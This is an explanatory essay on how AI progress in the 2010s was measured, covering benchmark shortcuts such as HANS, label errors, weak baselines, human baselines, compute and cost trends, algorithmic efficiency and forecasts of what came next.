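- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase from the premise.

BERT, the best of the four systems tested, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was right on at least 95% of the items where the shortcut works. Where the shortcut fails, random guessing would have scored 50%, but BERT was right on only 16% of the word-overlap items, 4% of the subsequence items and 16% of the constituent items.

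This objection greatly reduces the apparent improvement in one skill. The simplest of the four systems, which ignored word order, scored 72% on MultiNLI and 50% on HANS overall. BERT scored 12 points higher on MultiNLI but only about 4 points higher on HANS. These results show that the systems had hardly learned how word order affects inference. They don't show that the systems' other gains were false, because HANS tests only this skill and uses unusual sentences.

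The low scores on HANS probably came more from the training data than from the systems themselves. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, BERT scored almost 100%. Some of that improvement came from memorising templates, because BERT still failed completely on some kinds of sentence that the researchers had left out of the extra data.

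### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some test items have wrong official answers. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular datasets, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set. A program flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them.

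In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for ImageNet's validation photographs and accepted more than one where a picture showed several objects. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it might have only "desk" as its official label, so a system that answered "computer" was marked wrong. Under the new labels, recent models had improved considerably less than their official scores suggested. The original labels agreed with the new ones for only about 90% of the photographs, roughly the same as the best models. By 2020, a system could therefore gain points on ImageNet by imitating the original labelers' habits.

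Label errors could explain much of a rise in ImageNet top-1 accuracy from 88% to 90%, but not a rise from about 60% to almost 90%. They also make close rankings unreliable. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that a small network, ResNet-18, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabeled photographs in the test rose by 6 percentage points and the labels were corrected. The larger network had apparently learned to reproduce more of the labelers' mistakes.

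### Weak comparisons

Researchers usually show that a new method works by comparing it with older ones. If they tune their own method for months but copy the older methods' scores from earlier papers, the new method can score higher without being better.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared several designs for programs that predict the next word in a text, using an automatic search to tune them equally thoroughly. The LSTM, a network design from 1997, beat the newer designs that had supposedly replaced it. The tuned LSTM also set new records, so there had been progress, but better tuning explained more of the rise in scores, and new designs less, than it had seemed.

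The result was worse for metric learning, which trains a system to recognise that two pictures show the same kind of thing. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim compared old and new methods using the same network and the same amount of tuning. Papers had reported large gains over methods from around 2006, but under equal conditions the improvement was marginal, which casts doubt on most of the reported progress in methods. Some papers had paired their new method with a stronger network, and some had used the test data to decide when to stop training.

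Weak comparisons continued after the 2010s. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) repeats Bowman's complaint that researchers were still comparing new methods with the basic version of BERT from 2018, although much stronger models were easy to obtain.

This problem affects record scores less than claims about methods. The winner of the 2015 ImageNet contest labeled more photographs correctly than the 2012 winner, whatever the reason. Weak comparisons mainly affect explanations of progress, and they exaggerate its size only where the early scores came from poorly tuned methods.

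### What "superhuman" scores established

Systems passed the human baselines on SQuAD in 2018 and on GLUE in 2019. They agreed with the official answers more often than a particular group of people did, on items from the same source as their training data, but this did not establish that they understood language better than people.

A human baseline depends on which people are tested. On SQuAD, Jia and Liang took a majority vote of three people and got 92.6 on a sample of the data, slightly above the official baseline of 91.2. The choice of people matters much more on difficult items, such as those in HANS, where online workers scored 76% and linguists scored 97%.

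Systems also trained on many examples, while the people who set the GLUE baseline had seen only a few. MultiNLI has almost 393,000 training examples, written by the same kind of workers under the same instructions as the test items. A system can learn from them how these workers tend to phrase a contradiction. Some of a system's lead over people may therefore come from learning how the workers write.

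People and models with similar scores can also make very different mistakes. In the HANS experiment, online workers were right on 75% of the items where the shortcut works and 77% of those where it fails, so they evidently weren't using it. BERT averaged 97% and 12%. It would be hard to predict such a large difference from MultiNLI, where the same group of workers scored 92%, only eight points above BERT.

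Claims of human-level vision may also have depended on which photographs were used. The first system to beat the human baseline on ImageNet did so by only 0.16 percentage points. Recht and colleagues could change models' average top-5 accuracy by 10 points just by choosing different, correctly labeled photographs. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images, even those that were hardest for the models. If the same is true of ImageNet, a slightly different selection of photographs would have put people clearly ahead again.

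Problems with human baselines do not affect the trend in model scores, which are calculated without them. But these problems do rule out most claims that a particular model had become better than people at reading or seeing, because the model had only outscored the human baseline on a test.

### Which weaknesses did later models overcome?

Later models were much harder to distract and relied somewhat less on shortcuts. Gupta and colleagues trained 19 models of different sizes, most of them newer than BERT, and tested them on old and new challenges. The table gives the best result on each test, so different rows may show different models. BERT's figures average its scores on items where the shortcut works and items where it fails.

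| Test | Systems of 2017–2019 | Best model in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with a random distracting sentence, F1 | 56.0 (best of 16) | 85.0 |
| HANS, word overlap | 56% (BERT) | 98.9% |
| HANS, subsequence | 52% (BERT) | 70.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 57% (BERT) | 71.2% |

The distracting sentences had lost most of their effect, and the best score was only about four points below the human score of 89.2. The word-overlap problem was nearly solved, but the other two shortcuts still caused many errors. Better training data helped here too, as a model trained on WANLI, a more carefully made dataset, did well on every part of HANS.

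Increasing model size alone did not reliably fix this weakness. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which GPT-3 and the far smaller RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI, did about equally well on HANS. BERT still showed the weakness in *UNMASK* (2026), where a basic version with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the word-overlap items where the shortcut fails. A method for finding and counteracting shortcuts in the training data raised the score on those items to 54.3% while lowering the MultiNLI score by less than one point.

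Models with high scores could also make elementary mistakes. Gupta and colleagues tested models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. All scored over 89% on the standard test, but none reached 95% on even half of 53 simple checks of skills such as handling negation. But models that classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable no longer had trouble with the tests that researchers had designed to break them.

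Harder distractions still misled stronger models. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) gave GPT-4 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and added fake paragraphs that led to a plausible wrong answer. With four fake paragraphs, its F1 score fell from 91.1 to 77.0. That drop is about half what the 2017 systems lost to a single distracting sentence, even though the fake paragraphs were much more sophisticated.

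The most direct evidence about current models comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They removed all the nouns from MultiNLI items, which makes many of them impossible for a person to answer, and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

Share kept = (score without nouns − guessing score) ÷ (normal score − guessing score)

The seven language models that answer directly kept between 36% and 70%. On Adversarial NLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model and so left fewer clues, they kept 23% to 29%, except for two models from the OLMo family, which kept 14% and 19%. An eighth model, which reasons before it answers, kept about the same share on both tests.

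Models might do well without nouns because they had memorised MultiNLI, which has been on the internet for years. To find out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested them on new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Some items imitated MultiNLI's style and others avoided its best-known clues. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the imitations. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not" and "never", the models kept more of their advantage on the items that avoided those clues. Memorisation can't explain this, since no model had seen the items before.

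All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the new items without clues when the words were left intact. Current models can still exploit the old clues, but they no longer depend on them. There were only 148 items of this kind, and in most cases only one volunteer had checked the label. Even so, the scores are far above BERT's 4% to 16% on parts of HANS. The remaining weakness is in MultiNLI itself, which gives a high score both to a model that understands the sentences and to one that uses the clues.

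### Do benchmarks measure what their names promise?

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) takes the term "construct validity" from psychology. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. School mathematics problems have little construct validity as a test of reasoning if a system can solve them by recalling similar problems.

Many benchmarks come with no evidence that higher scores mean more capable systems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half used a contested definition of the ability they tested or no definition at all, and slightly less than half gave no justification or evidence that they measured it. The essay's conclusion that many benchmarks are largely useless goes too far, because a test can work well even if its makers never checked. *Quantifying construct validity in large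 language model evaluations* (2026) more practically proposes that researchers apply the formal models psychologists use to check their own tests.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. But tests of different abilities often agreed with each other about as well as tests of the same ability. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, mattered more than a shared subject. BBQ, a test of social bias, produced rankings closer to those of the reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests.

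This result weakens specific claims, such as that a model has improved at reasoning in particular. It gives more support to the general trend, because if tests with different names rank models in much the same order, a model that does well on one probably does well on many. However, the result applies to modern general-purpose models and provides little evidence about the specialized systems of the 2010s.

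Shortcuts have also changed form. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined how leading models solve difficult science problems. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers counted as correct came from guessing, trying out numbers or working backwards from a likely answer, without a valid derivation. Suppose one model scores 80% and gets 44.1% of its correct answers this way, while another scores 60% and gets 8.2% this way. If only valid solutions counted, the first would score about 45% and the second about 55%, reversing their ranking. An engineer who needs a number may not care how the model found it, but a high score is poor evidence of scientific reasoning when so many correct answers lack a valid derivation.

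## How much of the progress came from spending more?

By a rough calculation, 30% to 50% of the measured progress came from spending more on computing power, and the rest came from cheaper computing and better methods. These contributions are hard to separate because some of the most important new methods helped mainly on large computers, and finding them also cost money.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez in 2018, is the best-known estimate of its growth. They looked at well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and found that training compute rose about 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. The 2019 AI Index repeated this figure.

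They had two ways of estimating compute, which give nearly the same answer for AlexNet:

- Counting operations: 1.2 million photographs × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 operations per step × 3 (because training also works backwards through the network) = 4.9 × 10¹⁷
- Timing the hardware: 2 processors × 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second × 5.5 days × 33% (the assumed share of the processors' capacity in use) = 5.0 × 10¹⁷

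Amodei and Hernandez aimed to estimate training compute to within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size hardly matters when the rise is 300,000-fold. They also listed important results that needed little compute. Training the Transformer, for example, took about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet but less than a ten-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems instead of 15 and found much slower growth, with compute doubling about every six months from 2010 to 2022. At that rate, compute grows 1,000-fold in five years, compared with 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months.

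| Systems in the data of Sevilla and colleagues | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All, from AlexNet to AlphaZero (2012–2017) | 3.7 months |
| All, from AlphaZero to February 2022 | 4.5 months |
| All, from AlexNet to February 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Only the largest, from September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |

In the first row, the larger collection covers almost the same years as OpenAI's and gives almost the same result, so the number of systems does not explain the disagreement.

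Growth was slower over the whole period than in either part of it because the second trend line starts about twenty times lower than where the first one ends. The first line ends at about 10²¹ operations in December 2017, and the second begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹. DeepMind's Go programs had raised the end of the first line, and few developers used as much compute in the following years. According to an analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite, GPT-3, the language model that used the most compute in 2020, needed only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

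In "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning", Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the largest systems since late 2015 as a separate trend, though they first picked these systems by eye and are not confident in the distinction. Either way, six months is the better estimate of how long training compute took to double for the typical well-known model of the 2010s. The 3.4-month figure describes how fast the record for training compute rose in one exceptional five-year period.

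CSET warned in 2022 that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had reported, and that a slowdown might already have begun. Growth did slow, but it remained rapid. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

### The cost of training a model

Developers can get more compute by paying more or by waiting for cheaper chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated what developers paid for 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. The cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9).

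These costs include electricity and the value that the chips lost during the training run, but not the full price of the chips, which remain useful afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train by this method, on hardware that cost about $800 million to buy. As a check, Cottier and colleagues repeated the calculation with the prices cloud companies charge to rent chips. The resulting costs were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

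Cost estimates for single models in the 2010s are less reliable. Sevilla and colleagues quote outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, although GPT-3 used more compute. If both estimates were right, the cost of each operation would have fallen about elevenfold in less than three years. At the rate of hardware improvement that Cottier and colleagues assume, it would have fallen only a little more than twofold, so most of the gap probably reflects different ways of pricing the hardware.

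Spending and cheaper computing multiply each other, so logarithms are the natural way to divide the growth in compute between them:

Share due to spending = ln (growth in spending) ÷ ln (growth in compute)

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Growth in spending | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models since 2016 | 4.1-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year | 62% |
| Leading language models since 2020 | 5-fold a year | 3.5-fold a year | 78% |
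| From AlexNet to NASNet-A (2018) | 1,000-fold | about 170-fold | 74% |

The first row is the roughest because it combines the cost estimate with a separate estimate of compute for a somewhat different set of models. The second row uses Epoch AI's figures. The third comes from *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), which compared AlexNet with a later image-recognition network from Google. In that comparison, better hardware contributed only a sixfold improvement, and the rest came from using more processors or running them for longer. According to Epoch AI, longer runs alone have contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018.

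The cost of the final training run also excludes most staff costs and the cost of failed experiments. For four large language models from 2020 to 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost, and energy for only 2% to 6%.

### Better methods

Algorithmic efficiency rises when researchers find ways to reach the same score with less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet as a fixed target and calculated how much compute later networks needed to match it. By 2019, the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44:

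- Compute needed in 2019: 4.9 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 44 = 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations
- Number of halvings: ln 44 ÷ ln 2 = 5.5
- Time per halving: 84 months ÷ 5.5 = about 15 months (they give 16)

The most efficient network, Google's EfficientNet-B0, uses about half as many operations per photograph as AlexNet, which accounts for only a factor of two in the saving. The rest came from learning in fewer passes through the training photographs. EfficientNet-B0's total of 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations is enough for about four passes, compared with AlexNet's 90.

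The factor of 44 leaves out the compute used to find the better design. Google developed EfficientNet-B0 with an automated search, in which a program tries many possible networks. OpenAI estimated that an early search of this kind, which trained 12,800 networks, took at least 4,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet. Later searches used much less compute, but a gain in efficiency can still depend on heavy use of compute earlier.

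A fixed target also misses methods that help mainly at higher levels of accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results at many levels of accuracy. They estimated that better methods halved compute requirements every nine months and had been roughly as important as growth in compute. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's figure. Over seven years, a halving time of 25 months would make training about ten times more efficient, and one of 4 months about two million times.

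The study divided the credit between compute and new methods using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. Suppose a network scores 60% with old methods and little compute, 70% with old methods and much compute, 68% with new methods and little compute, and 84% with new methods and much compute. Compute adds 10 points if it is added first and 16 if it is added second, so it is credited with the average, 13 of the 24 points gained. New methods are credited with the other 11.

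| Order | Gain credited to compute | Gain credited to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then methods | 10 points | 14 points |
| Methods first, then compute | 16 points | 8 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13 points | 11 points |

The averages add up to the full gain of 24 points, but six of those points appear only when new methods and more compute are combined. Splitting those six equally is a convention, since no observation could show how many of them are due to each factor.

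For language models, the usual approach is to multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this product, called "effective compute". Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training compute for language models had grown by seven orders of magnitude over roughly a decade, while efficiency had risen 22,000-fold, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Compute would then account for 62% of the growth in effective compute for language models, and for about half in image recognition.

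Spending in turn accounts for 62% to 78% of the growth in compute. Multiplying the low figures gives 31% and multiplying the high ones gives 48%, hence the estimate of 30% to 50%. The estimate uses some data from after 2019 and counts only spending on computing. It leaves out researchers' salaries, which paid for much of the progress attributed here to better methods.

### Can methods and compute be separated?

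Recent work suggests that much of the gain from better methods depended on having more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. All of them together made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older network design that the Transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

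Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better training data, which brought the total to about 76. To explain the remaining gap, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. By extending the trend, they estimated an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, even an early version of the Transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

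With this effect included, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer contributed 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. Another 16% came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which researchers adopted only after 2020.

Researchers invented the Transformer in 2017 with little compute, but most of its measured benefit came later, as companies trained larger and larger models. Much of the efficiency gain in a chart over time therefore came from one invention whose value rose with spending, rather than from a steady stream of inventions.

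The evidence for this is only suggestive. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to about ten thousand times as many. They note that a more thorough search for the best LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate, which could be too high. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting a bias in the data might reduce the estimated progress by a factor of ten.

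*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the usual formula, in which capability is efficiency times compute, is wrong, because new methods have mostly improved large models. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available compute, and further progress requires more compute. The truth is probably between this and the usual formula, since Gundlach and colleagues found some gains that were the same at every scale.

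Better training data cannot explain the gains in the ImageNet contest after 2012, because the training photographs stayed the same, but it may explain part of the later progress in language. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared changes in training data and model design between 2019 and 2025 and found that better data contributed more, but they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

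Some efficiency gains depend on the compute used to train another model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train, but it learned by imitating BERT, so BERT had to be trained first.

### What does it cost to halve an error rate?

Thompson and colleagues approached the question from the other side and asked how much compute each improvement in scores had required. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), they examined 1,058 papers and fitted a power law:

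Compute = constant × (1 ÷ error rate)ᵃ

Theory suggests that the exponent, a, should be at least 4. A network's error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples. These networks have more parameters than training examples, so the network must also become at least four times as large. Training cost depends on the number of examples multiplied by the size of the network, so it rises by a factor of at least 16 (2⁴).

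In practice, the cost was much higher. The 2020 paper estimated an exponent of 9 for ImageNet, and a 2022 revision by Thompson and colleagues raised it to 12.5. Suppose it costs $1,000 to train a network that mislabels 20% of photographs, and the price of computing stays the same.

| Exponent | Cost at 20% error | Cost at 10% error | Cost at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (theoretical minimum) | $1,000 | $16,000 | $256,000 |
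| 9 (2020 estimate) | $1,000 | $512,000 | $262 million |
| 12.5 (2022 estimate) | $1,000 | $5.8 million | $34 billion |

Under the same law, doubling the compute lowers the error rate by only 5% to 7%, for example from 20% to about 19%. NASNet-A fits this range, because it halved AlexNet's error with slightly more than 1,000 times the compute.

Compute explained 71% of the variation in ImageNet error rates in the 2022 data. Adding the year of publication, as a stand-in for better methods, raised this to 82%. Three years of better methods lowered error rates as much as a tenfold increase in compute, which implies that efficiency doubled every 11 months, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of nine months.

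The regression can't isolate the effect of compute. Developers with the largest computers probably also had more skilled engineers and better data, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the effect of these. If so, halving the error by adding compute alone would take even more compute than the power law implies.

Wrong labels push the estimate in the other direction. The best error rate fell by 22%, from 11.5% in the 2020 paper to 9.0% in the revision. An estimated 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. If they accounted for 6 points of both error rates, the remaining error fell by 45%, from 5.5 to 3.0 points. Part of the enormous cost near the top of the scale may therefore come from matching wrong labels.

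Other researchers trained versions of one model in several sizes and found that progress took less compute. For NASNet, they got an exponent of 5.3. Thompson and colleagues object that such a result may only mean that the small versions were bad. If NASNet really improved that quickly, a version with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have beaten the record by more than two points, and no such model appeared. The objection is reasonable but not conclusive, since developers may have moved on to newer designs.

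### How the projections fared

Thompson and colleagues extended their power laws to estimate what future scores would cost. Two years later, the same calculation gave very different answers.

| Target | Projected cost in 2020 | Projected cost in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% error | $10¹¹ | $10⁹ |
| ImageNet, 1% error | $10²⁰ | $10¹⁶ |
| MS COCO (finding objects in photographs), 30% error | $10¹⁵ | $10⁶ |
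| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in text), 2% error | $10³⁵ | $10²² |

The projected cost of the MS COCO target fell from a quadrillion dollars to a million. In 2020 the data had shown large increases in compute with little improvement, which implied an exponent of about 50. With newer models, the estimate fell to 16. An error in the exponent has a huge effect on an extrapolation far beyond the data, so the dollar amounts were never useful as forecasts.

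Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They used the projections to argue that progress would stall unless researchers found much more efficient methods. Their 2021 article estimated that if recent gains continued, the ImageNet error would fall to 5% by 2025, and that training such a system would cost $100 billion. Because some ImageNet labels are wrong, that target has lost much of its meaning.

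Their broader warning was partly right, because efficiency did have to improve, and it did. But they underestimated how much developers would spend. The 2022 revision estimated that reaching 5% error on ImageNet would take 10²⁶ operations, and described the costs of its targets as prohibitive. The largest known training run, for the language model Grok 4, has since used about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. Companies were willing to spend that much on general-purpose language models, though nobody would have done so for a few more points on ImageNet.

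### Did more researchers mean more ideas?

The number of researchers grew along with the computers. In other fields, such growth has often brought diminishing returns. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), using a simple ratio:

Research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ number of researchers

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor. The paper also reports declines in farming and medicine.

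The same calculation for AI also suggests a decline. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2011 and 2019, and attendance at NeurIPS rose ninefold between 2012 and 2019. If either is a fair measure of research effort, and if algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet doubled every 16 months throughout the 2010s, research productivity fell by a factor of four to nine.

This measure probably exaggerates the fall in research productivity. Most of the additional researchers worked on translation, speech, games, medical images and many other problems, rather than on making image recognition cheaper. The measure counts these researchers but leaves out their progress.

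Progress can stay steady while research productivity falls, but only if research effort keeps growing. Chips improved at a steady rate for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers, and progress would slow if that hiring stopped. Estimates of the returns to AI software research are so uncertain that Epoch AI considers both strongly diminishing and self-accelerating progress plausible if AI systems take over the research.

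In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans identified a different problem. They examined citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited, and new papers were less likely to become highly cited. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who can't keep up with new work rely on papers that are already well known, so a good new idea may never get enough attention to spread.

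Parts of AI fit this description. Research became concentrated on fewer datasets, and researchers habitually compared new methods with BERT. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that a few inventions produced most of the gain in efficiency, and that thousands of papers proposed improvements that added little.

But the most important ideas in AI changed quickly. Deep networks replaced older methods of image recognition within about a year of AlexNet, and the Transformer replaced the LSTM within a few years. Benchmarks may have helped, because a new method that clearly beats the record attracts attention even if its inventors are unknown. Chu and Evans's data end in 2014, before most of the growth in AI papers, so they provide no direct test.

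### Did investment cause the progress?

The best-established causal link between spending and progress is that more compute raises benchmark scores. Researchers can train the same design with more or less compute and compare the scores. There is also little doubt that money buys compute. But neither fact shows that the investment recorded in the AI Index caused the decade's progress.

Most corporate AI investment went to companies that applied AI, for example in vehicles, drug discovery or retail, rather than to laboratories that set benchmark records. Even the most expensive training runs cost very little in comparison. If AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million, that was less than 0.1% of the $53.7 billion in corporate investment for 2017, a total that doesn't include internal spending of this kind.

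Better results also attracted money. Investment rose sharply after AlexNet's win, and Google bought DeepMind shortly after its first results on Atari games. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that media attention may have justified the cost of AlphaGo Zero. Because some of this money paid for the next results, a simple comparison of investment and benchmark performance can't separate cause from effect.

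Cheaper graphics processors could also have raised investment, publications and benchmark performance at the same time. They let researchers run more experiments and publish more papers, improved scores, and let start-ups sell products that would have been too expensive before.

Any series that rise or fall steadily over the same years will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. From 2013 to 2017, the logarithms of corporate AI investment and of the winning ImageNet error rate have a correlation of −0.95, a nearly perfect inverse relationship. A stricter test compares their yearly changes, which have a correlation of +0.42, meaning that the error rate tended to fall less in years when investment grew faster. Four yearly changes are far too few to show whether investment helped or slowed progress.

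Better evidence would require a change in one input that was unrelated to AI's success. The global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 came close. In 2021, graphics processors in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price, and the compute used for the largest models was growing more slowly than the compute used for ordinary ones. Sevilla and colleagues list the shortage as a possible reason for the slower growth, along with limited budgets, the difficulty of running thousands of chips together, and models that companies kept secret. Researchers would have to rule out these other explanations before using the shortage to measure how much progress depends on compute.

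## Could the trends of the 2010s have predicted what followed?

The trends of the 2010s were a fair guide to how much money and computing power would go into AI by the mid-2020s, but a poor guide to what AI systems would be able to do. Extending the investment curve from 2019 to 2025 would have overestimated 2025 investment by about a quarter. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match the best students in a famous mathematics contest around 2050, but it did so in 2025.

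### The AI Vibrancy Index

The first two editions of the AI Index condensed the field's growth into a single number, the AI Vibrancy Index, which Stanford HAI describes as an exploratory measure of the "liveliness" of AI. It combined AI papers in Scopus, enrolment in university AI courses, and venture capital for AI start-ups. For the 2018 edition, Shoham and colleagues divided each series by its own value in 2010 and gave the three equal weight:

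Index = (growth in papers + growth in enrolment + growth in venture capital) ÷ 3

The series that had grown most dominated the average, even though all three had equal weights. Suppose papers have doubled since 2010, enrolment has quadrupled and venture capital has grown twelvefold. The index is then 6. If papers rise by 10% the next year, enrolment rises by 20% and venture capital falls by 10%, the index falls to 5.9, although two of the three series grew. A geometric mean, which multiplies the three figures and takes the cube root, would rise by 6%.

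Something similar seems to have happened in the 2017 edition of the AI Index. According to VentureBeat, the only measures that declined in that report were venture capital and the Vibrancy Index itself. Shoham and colleagues acknowledged that venture capital largely drove the Vibrancy Index and encouraged readers to try other weights.

The enrolment series also changed between editions, from Stanford alone to several American universities. None of the three series measured what AI systems could do, which is a more serious limitation for forecasting. The index would have risen just as fast if large numbers of students and investors had entered a field that was making no progress.

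### Optimists and sceptics

On an optimistic reading of the late 2010s, activity and performance were rising together and would continue to do so. Shoham and colleagues reported improvement "across the board". For example, the time needed to train an image-recognition network on ImageNet with many processors fell from about an hour in June 2017 to four minutes in November 2018. But they warned that human-level results on specific tasks did not show that the systems could generalize to others.

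OpenAI's analysis of training compute provided a stronger argument. Amodei and Hernandez thought the rapid growth in compute could well continue for some years and that it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of 2018. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued from the history of AI that general methods able to use more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise.

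The best-known sceptic was Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he listed ten limits of deep learning, including that it needed enormous numbers of examples, transferred poorly to slightly different conditions and could not reliably tell causes from correlations. He cited as evidence Jia and Liang's finding that a single misleading sentence could make the best reading systems give wrong answers. Marcus wanted researchers to keep using deep learning, but he thought they would have to combine it with other techniques, such as programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules, to reach general intelligence.

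Others predicted a new "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest like those of the 1970s and late 1980s. In *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way* (2018), the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski cited problems with self-driving cars, one of which had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March. He also saw OpenAI's compute figures as a bad sign, because developers were using exponentially more computing power for what he considered modest gains. A SupplyChainBrain opinion piece on the 2017 AI Index accepted that the field and the market were vibrant, but described the technology as dependent on the "brute force" of computers and limited by its training data.

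The two sides mostly agreed on the facts. They disagreed about whether developers could keep increasing compute, and whether systems would learn new skills as a result. The optimists were right on both points. Investment fell sharply after 2021 but recovered within a few years, and no AI winter followed.

Marcus was right about the weaknesses of the systems he examined, and some of them persisted for years. His conclusion that deep learning needed to be combined with other techniques is harder to judge. Language models improved greatly with the same basic method, but today's models also run programs and use other tools, which is arguably a version of the combination he recommended.

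### What researchers expected

The decade's most cited forecasts come from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would be able to do various tasks, and 352 replied. The table shows when the typical respondent thought there would be a 50% chance that AI could do each task.

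| Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | about 2022 | No robot could do this by 2022 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Language models did so for widely used languages by about 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | about 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 |
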